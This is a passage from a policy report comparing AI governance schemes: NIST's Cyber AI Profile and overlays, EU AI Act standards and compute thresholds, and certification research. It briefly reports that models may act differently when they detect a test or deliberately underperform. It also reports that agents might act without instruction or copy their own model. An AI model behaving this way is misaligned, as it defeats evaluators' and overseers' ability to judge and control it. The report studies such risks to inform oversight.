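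An organisation usually makes two profiles for itself. The current profile describes which outcomes it already achieves and how well, and the target profile describes the outcomes it wants to achieve. The organisation turns the difference between them into a work plan. NIST and industry groups also write community profiles, in which they do some of the selecting and ranking of outcomes for organisations with similar needs.

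Neither framework sets an outcome that every user must reach. A 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use the CSF, but each agency still chooses its own targets. NIST's older Risk Management Framework is easy to confuse with the AI Risk Management Framework because their names are so similar. The older framework belongs with the baselines, because it describes how agencies select, assess and approve controls from SP 800-53.

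NIST connects the two designs by publishing tables that match CSF outcomes to SP 800-53 controls. An organisation that wants to manage credentials better can look up the controls that would help. The tables are informative only, so choosing an outcome does not commit the organisation to any particular control.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's most detailed attempt to fit the CSF to AI is a December 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It goes through all 106 CSF subcategories for each of three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to improve security, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

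For each subcategory and focus area, the draft proposes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) and gives AI-specific considerations and references. Megas and colleagues say that "foundational" does not mean low priority, and that organisations should consider every subcategory. They call the ranking subjective because it is based on observation and expert judgement, and they expect organisations to raise or lower priorities to suit their own risks.

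The draft gives priority 1 under Secure to the entry on the services an organisation depends on. Under this entry, the organisation should know which business results rely on AI, and users should know how to recognise mistakes. The bank could apply this by telling recruiters that the CV tool handles two-column layouts badly. The entry on understanding the organisation's mission gets priority 3 in all three areas, with the comment "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

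This comment distinguishes the general parts of the profile from the AI-specific ones. Where it appears, the drafters found nothing about AI that needs separate treatment, and the organisation can rely on its existing security programme. Everything else in the profile is an addition for AI. This distinction has proved hard to make, and NIST devoted a public working session to it in April 2026.

### Four options for ranking priorities

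Readers of the draft had asked for clearer definitions, a better account of the method, different labels and an extra level. They also asked what it meant when a subcategory had different priorities in different focus areas. NIST presented four options to the participants.

| Option | What would change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep three levels and improve their definitions |
| 2 | Add a fourth level for activities to address first |
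| 3 | Rank by how far AI-specific needs differ from traditional security |
| 4 | Drop the priorities and keep the explanations and references |

The slides apply each option to the subcategory on managing identities and credentials. Under Secure, an AI system may need its own account so the organisation can trace what the system did. Under Thwart, the text includes no AI-specific measure. It states only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply" and that they are urgent because AI makes it easier for attackers to obtain credentials. The original scheme gives both priority 1.

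The two top scores have different causes. Under Secure, the federal hospital would have to take a new step, giving the CV tool its own account so that staff can tell the tool's actions from a recruiter's in the logs. Under Thwart, it would do sooner what it should have done anyway, such as requiring a second login step. AI can make a general requirement more urgent without changing what it requires, and a single score cannot show whether an organization must do something new or only act sooner.

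Option 3 is meant to solve this by ranking only the difference AI makes. In the sample on the slide, the difference is "minimal" under Secure, where the text describes a new measure, and "substantial" under Thwart, where it describes none. These labels may be placeholders. If they are real ratings, they seem to be reversed, and users would probably find them harder to follow than the original numbers.

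NIST prefers option 4, a profile without priorities. It argues that such a profile suits more kinds of organisation, works better alongside other CSF profiles and will last longer, since AI changes quickly and a ranking may go out of date. Removing the priority numbers would also end the uncertainty in the Defend column, where a priority could refer to an opportunity to use AI or to a precaution against its mistakes. According to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), the profile's stability over time was also a theme of a workshop in January.

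These are reasonable arguments, but in the feedback that NIST summarised on its slides, readers asked for a better ranking, and none asked NIST to drop it. The profile has 318 combinations of its 106 subcategories and three focus areas, and the numbers are the quickest guide to where to begin. A bank with a security department can read the explanations and make its own ranking, but a CV-tool company with eight employees may not have the time, so option 4 would be harder for the company.

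Legal risk might also affect the choice. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a page by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark. If the bank suffered a breach after skipping a subcategory that NIST had marked "1", a plaintiff could ask why the bank skipped it. The bank could answer more easily if the profile did not rank subcategories.

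NIST has made a similar change elsewhere. In December 2026, it responded to comments by releasing a revised cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturing that removes the "criticality tables" and clarifies that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory (NIST, 2026). This does not settle the matter for the Cyber AI Profile, but it shows that option 4 is realistic.

### What "standard cybersecurity practices apply" means

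Participants in the April session also discussed the comment that marks an entry where the drafters found nothing specific to AI. Readers had told NIST that the phrase was ambiguous, that organisations might already define "standard practices" differently and that it could conflict with existing regulations. NIST offered three definitions, which share this basic meaning but differ on what the organisation should then do.

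| Definition | What follows for the organisation |
|---|---|
| Current | Its security programme is sufficient for AI systems |
| New definition A | It should still make sure that applicable safeguards cover AI components, their connections and their outputs |
| New definition B | Its security programme is sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk |

NIST asked whether a situation could meet one definition but not another. The bank could be in such a situation if its staff patch ordinary servers every month but have never put the CV tool's machine-learning libraries on the patching list. Under definition A, the bank has more to do, because a general safeguard does not yet cover an AI component. Under definition B, the bank could judge the risk acceptable and leave the libraries unpatched.

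NIST prefers definition B, but definition A makes the better distinction because it treats the general requirements as a minimum that extends to AI, a kind of component that organisations are likely to overlook. The word "sufficient" is a weakness in both the current definition and B, because NIST can report that it found no AI-specific need but does not know whether the bank's security programme is adequate.

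NIST favours the phrase "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is a weaker claim than the definition behind it, since it describes only the result of NIST's search. It also avoids implying that readers can stop thinking about AI in that entry.

After the sessions, NIST planned to complete an initial public draft. NTIA, another federal agency, reports that NIST is strengthening the profile's coverage of AI agents and of "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting users who are already inside. NIST's project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*.

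### Profiles of the AI Risk Management Framework

The Cyber AI Profile deals only with security, so it leaves out most of what could go wrong for a job applicant. The AI RMF is broader, and its best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (confident but false output), harmful bias, weak information security and problems with components from other suppliers. It suggests just over 200 actions, organized by the framework's subcategories.

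If the CV tool runs on a language model, several of these risks apply. The model might invent a qualification when summarising a nurse's CV, or give lower scores to people with certain names. One of the profile's suggested actions is to measure performance across demographic groups. This is more specific than the framework's general outcome on fairness and bias, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups, and the maker may choose other actions or none.

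AI 600-1 covers generative AI in every sector, so it is a horizontal profile. NIST has also begun a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) describes a plan to adapt the AI RMF to systems that have to behave predictably, fail safely and lose performance gradually rather than suddenly. The profile is also meant to account for old equipment and sites that are far apart.

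The same general outcome can require very different engineering in different systems. An AI system that controls a water pump may need a simple backup controller that takes over if the model behaves strangely. If the CV tool stops working, the hospital's recruiters can read the CVs themselves. Health care counts as critical infrastructure in the US, but recruitment software is not used to run wards, so the new profile would probably have little effect on the tool.

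Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to help operators pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. A power company, for example, could then write those requirements into its contracts. The note contains no outcomes or priorities yet. Sheh and Stanley ask operators to submit use cases, existing policies and points of confusion, and on its *Concept Note* page NIST invites them to join a group that will comment on the work.

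NIST is revising the AI RMF itself at the same time, according to the web page for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The page also reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. One group of outcomes in the 2023 text is about diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk, so NIST will have to rewrite or delete it.

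The instruction does not mention the outcome on fairness and bias, which matters most to the CV tool's applicants, so that outcome may stay in the framework. The Generative AI Profile has entries on information integrity and environmental impact, which are close to two of the subjects on the list, but the instruction names only the framework. In the meantime, a bank that cites "the NIST AI RMF" in a contract should specify the version, or its supplier's duties could become unclear when the text changes.

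### The CV tool under a baseline and under a profile

Suppose an assessor finds four problems in how an organisation uses the CV tool. Recruiters share one login. Nobody has scanned the tool for vulnerabilities since its maker replaced the model. The organisation has dropped a control without recording why. The tool scores men 5 points higher than women. The table compares the federal hospital, which uses the moderate baseline and has adopted the draft overlay, with the bank, which has written target profiles from the CSF and the AI RMF.

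| Problem | Federal hospital: baseline and overlay | Bank: profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login | A failed control, because each user needs a separate identity | A gap, if the bank's target includes managing identities |
| No scan after a model change | A failed control, if the hospital adopted the overlay's timing | A gap only if the bank chose similar timing |
| Control dropped without a reason | A fault in the security plan | Nothing to report, because the bank may choose its own controls |
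| Gap of 5 points between men and women | No failure unless the hospital set a lower limit as a quality metric | A gap if nobody evaluated bias, or if the bank set a lower limit |

The baseline gives the assessor much more to check on security. NIST publishes assessment procedures for the controls in SP 800-53, and the assessor marks each part as satisfied or not. If the tool fails on some part, the authorising official can still accept the risk, allow its use and approve a plan to correct the problem later, much as Maker B's managers could accept a biased tool under ISO/IEC 42001. But here the official is accepting a departure from controls that NIST selected, and the security plan lists those controls.

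The baseline gives the assessor less to use on bias than the AI RMF does. In the draft overlay's discussion of analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias, but the control requires an analysis and sets no limit on the result. The AI RMF has an outcome on evaluating bias and documenting the results, although a bank could meet it by measuring and recording the 5-point gap without doing anything to reduce it.

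The bank could make its profile stricter by writing a 3-point limit into its contract with the maker. Without a contract, it can lower its target whenever it likes. The federal hospital can change its security plan, but it has to record a reason, and the authorising official has to accept the risk.

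## Which kind of requirement keeps up with changing AI capabilities

NIST prefers a Cyber AI Profile without priorities partly because a ranking may soon go out of date. Almost any text about AI has the same problem. One solution is to revise the text often, and another is to word it so that what organisations have to do changes without a revision. Context-specific requirements use the second approach, because each organisation works out what the text means for its current system. A minimum requirement can also use it if it states a result and leaves the technique open.

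### The case for leaving the content to each organisation

The argument that context-specific requirements keep up better has three premises:

1. AI capabilities change faster than committees can revise the texts they have agreed.
2. Organisations reassess their risks after each change.
3. Organisations know what has changed.

If all three are true, the bank that uses the CV tool will adjust its controls within weeks of an update, when a standards committee would still be discussing a first draft.

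Standards committees are slow. In August 2023, ISO and IEC registered a project to write a common classification of AI methods and capabilities, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42102*. In October 2024 the responsible subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), supported a nine-month extension over an objection from the United Kingdom. The new publication date is 30 April 2027, 44 months after the project was registered.

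Standards fall behind AI partly because AI changes quickly, but also because standards are slow to revise. Adam Leon Smith points out in a newsletter that the revision of the European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, although cement has changed little in that time. Slow revision also affects context-specific requirements, because a committee has to agree on the process that organisations follow and revise it if a new kind of AI makes it inadequate.

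ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology nevertheless leans towards flexible standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) held a workshop in January with 125 participants, who concluded that standards work should move beyond narrow technical specifications towards system-level governance. They also decided that AI that acts in the physical world needs standards immediately, so they still wanted some standards for particular kinds of system.

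The premise that organisations reassess their risks after each change is weaker, because they often have reasons not to. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when something significant changes, but the maker of the CV tool initially decides what counts as significant. A reassessment takes staff time, may delay a release and may reveal a problem that is expensive to fix.

EU law adds to this incentive, because a tool already on the market when the high-risk rules start generally becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly. A maker that replaces the language model in such a tool in 2028 therefore saves a lot of work if it can call the replacement minor. An authority can dispute this only if it finds out about the replacement.

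Reassessment also takes expertise. The bank can hire a statistician to test a new version, but the shop owner cannot. Even specialists may be unsure what a new capability implies. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes officials' thinking about agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

The biggest difficulty is getting information about changes. If the CV tool runs on another company's language model, a change to that model passes through two companies before it reaches the bank. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation on capabilities and limitations up to date for the companies that build on them, and ETSI's baseline requires operators to warn end-users before a model update. The bank cannot reassess a change it hasn't been told about, so a context-specific requirement keeps up only where fixed minimum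 requirements like these oblige companies to report changes.

The hospital may still learn very little from a notice. If the release notes say "improved reasoning", the hospital cannot tell whether the tool now ranks nurses with career breaks lower. Somebody has to run the old and new versions on the same CVs to find out, and the maker can do this once for all its customers.

### Minimum requirements that can last

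A fixed minimum requirement can remain useful through several generations of technology if it states an outcome, the outcome still matters, and people can work out how to achieve it with current methods. For example, ETSI's rule that an AI system may have only the permissions it needs applies both to a tool that scores CVs and to one that writes to applicants and books interviews, even though the second needs different permissions.

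Some numerical limits go out of date faster than others. An accuracy limit based on what technology could achieve in 2024 will soon be too easy to meet. A 3-point limit on the gap between men's and women's scores reflects how much inequality people are prepared to accept, so better language models are no reason to change it. The committee might still have to replace the test set, because developers can train on a test that has circulated for long enough.

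The EU also uses a clause that is meant to keep up with technology without being amended. It requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged "state of the art" when they meet the AI Act's requirements. For the committees that draft harmonised standards, the European Commission defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and "accepted as good practice in technology". This does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental.

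The reference to a given time lets the duty change without a new text, but the conditions about consolidated findings and accepted practice slow that change. Suppose researchers publish a reliable defence against instructions hidden in CVs in January 2028. Three large makers adopt it that summer, and most of the others follow in 2029. A maker without the defence probably meets the state of the art in January 2028 and probably falls short of it by the end of 2029, but nobody can identify the day its duty changed.

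The clause also depends on incentives, expertise and information. Makers collectively influence what counts as accepted practice, so an industry that is slow to adopt a defence delays the legal requirement to use it. A market surveillance authority has to know what competent makers currently do, and much of that is confidential. The clause also gives little guidance on new problems. According to Smith, the EU has asked for standards in areas where no state of the art exists yet.

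A harmonised standard can even delay changes to a duty that the law allows to change over time. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it keeps the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws or replaces the citation, even if better methods have appeared. Without a cited standard, a provider has to check current practice itself. Medical device makers were in this position when harmonisation under the EU's newer device laws ran late, and they used "state-of-the-art" standards in the meantime.

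### The record since 2023

If tailored documents keep up better, they should also tend to appear sooner after a technology changes. The dates give some evidence on this.

| Date | Scheme | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | EU | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| July 2024 | NIST | NIST publishes the Generative AI Profile |
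| April 2025 | EU | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | EU | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August |
| August 2025 | EU | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| August 2025 | NIST | NIST publishes a concept paper for its AI overlays |
| October 2025 | EU | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for late 2026 |
| January 2026 | NIST | NIST publishes an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay |
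| July 2026 | EU | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286, and lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | EU | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| October 2026 | NIST | NIST renames the overlays and lists no initial public draft |

The EU took 41 months to go from its first request for standards to its first citation of one, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. One standard cannot cover all ten topics in the request, and the European Parliament reported later that month that the other standards were still under development. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

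The second deadline was never very realistic. On 23 June 2025, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC just ten weeks, though they had reported significant delays the previous September. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources, the size and diversity of the committee, and the novelty of some requirements.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to drop some of their normal procedure so that standards could come out earlier. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A mistake found during the enquiry would therefore remain in the standard until the second edition.

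In July 2026, lawmakers also gave providers more time. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cite the late standards as one reason, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission had first proposed these as the latest possible start dates, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they mean the rules will start even if the remaining standards are late again.

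Late standards hurt some providers more than others. When standards on the cybersecurity of radio equipment were missing, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, according to Smith. Makers of biometric AI could face the same problem, whereas the maker of the CV tool would mainly lose a ready-made method.

NIST was much faster with its Generative AI Profile. A presidential order of 30 October 2023 gave the agency 270 days, and it published the profile on the last day. The overlays have taken longer. On 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI.

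These intervals measure different things. NIST can publish guidance on its own authority, whereas European standards need agreement among national bodies and other interested parties. A harmonised standard also has legal effect, so its drafters have to match it to the law clause by clause. The intervals also start at different stages of the work. NIST had set up a working group on generative AI months before the presidential order, and a concept paper already contains some of the thinking that European drafters do after a standardisation request. With so few documents, one unusual delay could change the result of the comparison.

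Even so, the release dates don't show that tailored documents arrive sooner. ISO/IEC 42001, a horizontal standard, came out before the Generative AI Profile and long before any finished overlay. NIST produced its broad profile quickly, while its more detailed overlays are taking longer. EN 18286 was late, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector, so its delay cannot show that sector standards would have been faster. The dates better fit the explanation that one agency writing voluntary guidance can move faster than a committee that needs consensus on a text with legal effect.

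Official guidance can also be late when no standards committee is involved. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released a draft on 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### AI agents as a test

An AI agent takes in information and acts towards a goal, such as by sending messages or running software, often with little supervision. Suppose the maker upgrades the CV tool so that it also searches for candidates, writes to them and books interviews. A recruiter can correct a ranking mistake after noticing it, but cannot take back a message the tool has sent to an applicant.

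| Scheme | Text specific to agents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Passages on autonomy, tool use and safeguards for agents | July 2025 |
| NIST's overlays | Descriptions of two planned overlays, for single agents and groups of agents | August 2025 |
| EU guidance on transparency | Agents as an example of systems that must identify themselves | May 2026, in draft |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Ten key practices for incidents in training and testing agents | October 2026 |
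| ISO/IEC 42001 | None among its 38 controls | None |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements | None, but the general definition of an AI system covers agents | None |

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to include agents, so it does not treat agents as a separate category. The upgraded CV tool is therefore still a high-risk system, and its maker will have the same duties on logging, oversight and accuracy without any change to the law. But nobody has yet settled what "commensurate" human oversight means when the tool sends two hundred messages overnight.

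The transparency requirement is clearer. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission first released its guidance on this duty as a draft on 8 May 2026, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). The guidance applies the duty to agents, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that people must be told at the start of the first interaction. The CV tool must therefore identify itself when it first writes to a nurse, but not when it only exchanges data with a job site's software. This fixed disclosure requirement carried over to agents with very little extra text.

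In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on agent standards, including standards for identity and security (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued the first substantial US text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The text is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

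Older requirements already covered much of the document's opening practice, on technical controls. Eight of its ten parts refer to outcomes in the 2024 edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as limiting access, and a ninth refers to NIST's existing guide to incident response. The remaining part, on giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task, has no such reference. The framework's outcomes were therefore still relevant, but an organisation that read only the framework might not have thought of restricting messages between agents or stopping an agent from copying its own model.

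A minimum requirement that states an outcome stops being adequate when a new capability causes a kind of harm that the outcome does not describe. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident has one such gap because it treats an information system as the target of harm. NIST, NSA and CISA add a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of harm, because an agent can take significant actions that nobody instructed without a security breach. For example, the hospital's CV tool could offer a nurse a job without permission, even if there were no attacker and no data leaked.

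Tailored documents can instead stop fitting a tool when its capabilities change. A federal hospital that adopted NIST's overlay for predictive AI would have controls for a model that scores CVs. After the upgrade, that overlay would no longer fit the tool. The tool would fall partly under the planned overlays for agents, which do not exist yet. The hospital would still have its baseline and its duty to assess new risks.

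### Requirements triggered by capability

A third design sets requirements in advance but applies them only when a model becomes capable enough. The standard's writers do not need to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, but they do need a way to recognise it.

The AI Act uses the amount of computing as a stand-in. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The usual estimate for a language model is

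operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.002 × 10^25 operations,

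which is just over the threshold. With 16.6 trillion tokens the result is 9.96 × 10^24, just under it, although nobody could tell the two models apart in use.

A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that the model does not pose such risks despite the computing used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the model's autonomy and access to tools.

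The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it. Its weakness is that the computing needed for a given ability changes over time. If better methods halve that amount every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2025 would take only 3 × 10^24 in 2027, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities. The Act lets the Commission amend the figure to reflect such improvements, so this trigger too depends on the Commission revising it in time.

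The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can carry out these duties. Independent experts led the drafting, which took about nine months and finished roughly two months late. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory then plans safeguards for each tier and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every signatory must define tiers, but each chooses where its tiers begin.

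The Code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard because, as the European Parliament notes, only a harmonised standard can bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission nevertheless presents the Code as a comparable tool. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

Developers had written their own capability thresholds before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up entirely new routes to such harm,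 and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

US states have attached legal duties to computing thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A model trained on 16.7 trillion tokens would need about a trillion parameters to reach the state threshold.

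| Scheme | Trigger | Who sets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Lawmakers and the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Code of Practice | Tiers of model capability | Each signatory | Safeguards, and a decision on whether to go ahead |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability | OpenAI | Safeguards before release or during development |
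| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The state legislature | Transparency reports, incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety framework |

California's law combines the two kinds of trigger. Computing power and revenue determine which companies must publish a framework, and each company then sets the capability thresholds in it. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions.

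Companies can revise their own thresholds faster than any committee can, but they can also loosen them. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks, so a signatory cannot drop that subject by editing its own framework. Being able to update a framework quickly does not mean a developer will follow it.

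### Models that improve after training

Capability triggers can miss improvements made to a model after its developer has counted the operations. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train. Its developer then uses another 5 × 10^23 to teach it to plan long tasks, which brings the total to 9.5 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. Customers connect the model to a browser and a payment system, and let it work on each problem for an hour instead of a minute. These last two changes add nothing to the training total, but the model may now do things that its developer never tested.

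The AI Act counts computing used to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's threshold also includes computing the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. That closes part of the gap, but neither law counts the computing customers use when they run the model.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies the model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 4 × 10^24. The maker of the CV tool might use a hundred-thousandth of this to adapt the model to recruitment. It would then have no duties as a model provider, but it would still be responsible for the CV tool as a high-risk system.

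Triggers based on capability can handle these cases better. The Code requires a signatory to update its report on a model if further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes the model's capabilities. It also requires updates on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This again raises the question of who decides whether a change is material, but the six-month limit prevents a developer from postponing that decision indefinitely.

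### How far capability tests can carry a requirement

A capability threshold is useful only if a test can reliably show whether a model has reached it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 9 of 20. Its score is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 66%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold. A larger set of tasks would narrow the interval, but difficult tasks are expensive to write.

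The score also depends on how hard the testers try. With better tools and more time, the same model might complete 13 tasks and cross the threshold. A developer that wants to release the model has little reason to look for tools that would raise its score. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, or deliberately perform below their ability. The Code requires signatories to guard against both weak testing and this kind of deception, and in many cases to use independent evaluators.

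One answer is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If extra safeguards applied at 30%, the model that scored 45% would need them without further argument. Some harmless models would also need them, which is easier to justify when the risk is attacks on hospitals than when it is clumsy marketing emails. A computing threshold avoids most of these measurement problems, so it works reasonably well for deciding which models to test, but not for interpreting the results.

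Neither kind of trigger would do much to prevent bias in the CV tool, because a weak model can mark women down as easily as a strong one. A change of model would be a more useful trigger than a capability threshold. A standard could require the maker to compare men's and women's scores again whenever it replaces the underlying model, and to send every customer the result. An auditor could check this against the release log without judging how capable the new model is. However, the maker would still depend on its own supplier to report changes made under the same model name.

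## What certification to management system standards has achieved

Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only a year or two ago, which is too recent to show whether certified companies treat people better. Older standards for quality, the environment and workplace safety require a similar cycle of planning, internal audit, management review and correction. Researchers have compared firms certified to these older standards with uncertified firms for more than twenty years, and their results are the best available guide to what a common management process achieves.

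### Three things a study can measure

Compliance can mean that an organisation holds a certificate, that it carries out the requirements, or that it does less harm. People often confuse these meanings, partly because it is much easier to count certificates than to measure the other two.

| What a study measures | Usual evidence | For the maker of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a certificate | Certifiers' lists | The maker has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
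| Carrying out the requirements | Site visits, interviews, internal records | Staff test every release for bias, as the maker's procedures require |
| Reducing harm | Injury statistics, emissions data | The gap between men's and women's scores narrows |

Suppose 100 makers hold certificates, 60 of them test every release, and 30 of those 60 then narrow the gap. Counting certificates would overstate the number of improved tools more than threefold.

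The other 40 makers' failure to test is an example of decoupling, which means adopting a standard on paper without changing daily practice. Decoupling is profitable when customers ask for a certificate but cannot see whether the maker follows the standard. A maker might write a good testing procedure, produce a careful report in the month before each audit, and release untested versions for the rest of the year. It would save most of the cost of testing and keep its customers.

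### Why certified and uncertified firms are hard to compare

Even a real difference in harm between certified and uncertified firms may not be caused by the standard. A well-run factory has fewer accidents and also passes audits more easily, so certified factories could be safer on average even if certification changed nothing. This selection effect can also make certification look less effective than it is, if firms with bad records seek certificates to reassure customers or regulators.

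An invented example shows how researchers try to remove it. One hundred factories obtain a safety certificate, and 100 similar ones do not. The figures are injuries per year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that obtain a certificate | 800 | 480 |
| Factories that do not | 1,000 | 750 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards suggests that certified factories have 36% fewer injuries (480 against 750), and comparing the certified group with its own past suggests a fall of 40% (from 800 to 480). But injuries also fell by a quarter in the uncertified factories, perhaps because machines got safer everywhere. If the certified group had followed the same trend, its injuries would have fallen from 800 to 600. They fell to 480, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

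The method accounts for differences between factories that existed before certification, but not for other changes that happen around the same time as certification. If factories tend to certify just after they hire a better safety manager, the estimated effect of certification will include improvements made by the manager.

### OHSAS 18001 and workplace injuries

The strongest evidence that certification reduces harm concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard introduced in 1999 and since replaced by ISO 45001. It required procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and set no maximum number of injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' confidential records with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from individual workplaces between 1995 and 2016. They matched certified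 workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared them using difference-in-differences.

One study found that workplaces that went on to certify already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, total cases were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties were 24% lower.

LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast about an earlier version of the study, describes the design in more detail. LRQA sells certification and its guest chaired the ISO committee on workplace safety, so neither is a neutral judge of the result, but the description of the data is useful. Ten large certifiers supplied the names, addresses and dates of just over 1,300 US certifications. The government survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers that receive it must answer. In that earlier version, the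 estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

The data describe single workplaces, so a certified factory does not get mixed up with an uncertified one under the same owner. They also come from a compulsory survey rather than from managers' opinions about whether certification had helped. But employers still count the injuries themselves. Managers with a new safety target might discourage staff from reporting small injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit of certification, while better record-keeping would make the benefit look smaller.

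Results from Spain are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
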